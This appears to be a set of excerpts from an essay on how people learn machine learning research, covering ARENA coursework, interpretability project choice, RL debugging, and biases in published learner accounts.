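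Learners get round this by borrowing a published open problem. *On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a learner who is working through ARENA alone and preparing for a project on circuits. The learner wants to find out whether the parts of a model that do a task on one prompt also do it on others, a question taken from an Anthropic paper that reported success on only about a quarter of the prompts tested. An AI assistant will write nearly all the code, so the project will test whether a learner can come to understand work without typing it. A published open problem is a sensible start, but the paper doesn't show whether it is tractable for one person with an assistant.

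Learners may also put off choosing for too long. A commenter on the ARENA alumnus's guide calculated that someone covering one day of material a week would take 20 weeks to finish before starting a project.

The choice depends partly on what the learner enjoys, and a person has to try some of researchers' daily work to find that out, even after reading a guide that describes it. While applying for a three-month research programme, Deco struggled to get excited about writing papers and applying for funding, and decided to aim for engineering work instead.

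Of these skills, choosing a question is probably the hardest to put into writing, because the standards for a good question are collective, in Collins's sense, and change with the field. Still, part of the skill could be written down but hasn't been. Researchers rarely publish the ideas they rejected or what they expected from the ones they pursued. A collection of such notes, with the eventual results, would let beginners practise predicting how ideas will turn out.

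### Who writes these accounts

People who give up in the first week seldom write about it. People who finish without much trouble seldom do either, because they have little to tell. Most accounts therefore come from people who struggled and then got something to work, and even the stalled attempts here ended with a partly successful agent. These accounts probably make machine learning look harder than it is for those who persist and easier than it is for everyone else.

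Reinforcement learning is also over-represented, and its results vary widely from run to run. Rahtz's ratio of four hours of debugging to one of coding may therefore not apply to an interpretability project on GPT-2, where an experiment takes seconds.

Writers with more experience may instead have forgotten what once confused them. *My Reinforcement Learning Learnings* presents workflows and intuitions written down after two years and thousands of runs. Rahtz admits that his advice to record more measurements may partly reflect hindsight, since he now knows which ones would have exposed his bugs. The ARENA alumnus gives advice on studying alone without having done it, and already knew much of the theory before the course.

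Deco asked the AI model Claude to edit the post, partly to save time, and published the edited version with the original and the prompt. Polished lessons such as "Imposter syndrome is data, not truth" may therefore reflect Claude's style as much as Deco's own conclusions.

When learners say they could have learned something only by doing it, that claim also needs checking against what they had read. They sometimes discover through failure what a text had already told them, as the Pong graduate may have done with random seeds. That suggests a problem with timing or attention, and a reminder built into the training program might work better than another paragraph in the text.

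Notes made during the work avoid some of these distortions. ARENA's exercise writers use them. *How ARENA course material gets made* describes an author who replicates a result, then looks back at the replication to work out what students will find difficult. Rahtz logged his hours for the first time on this project, so he knew that debugging had taken four times as long as writing the code.
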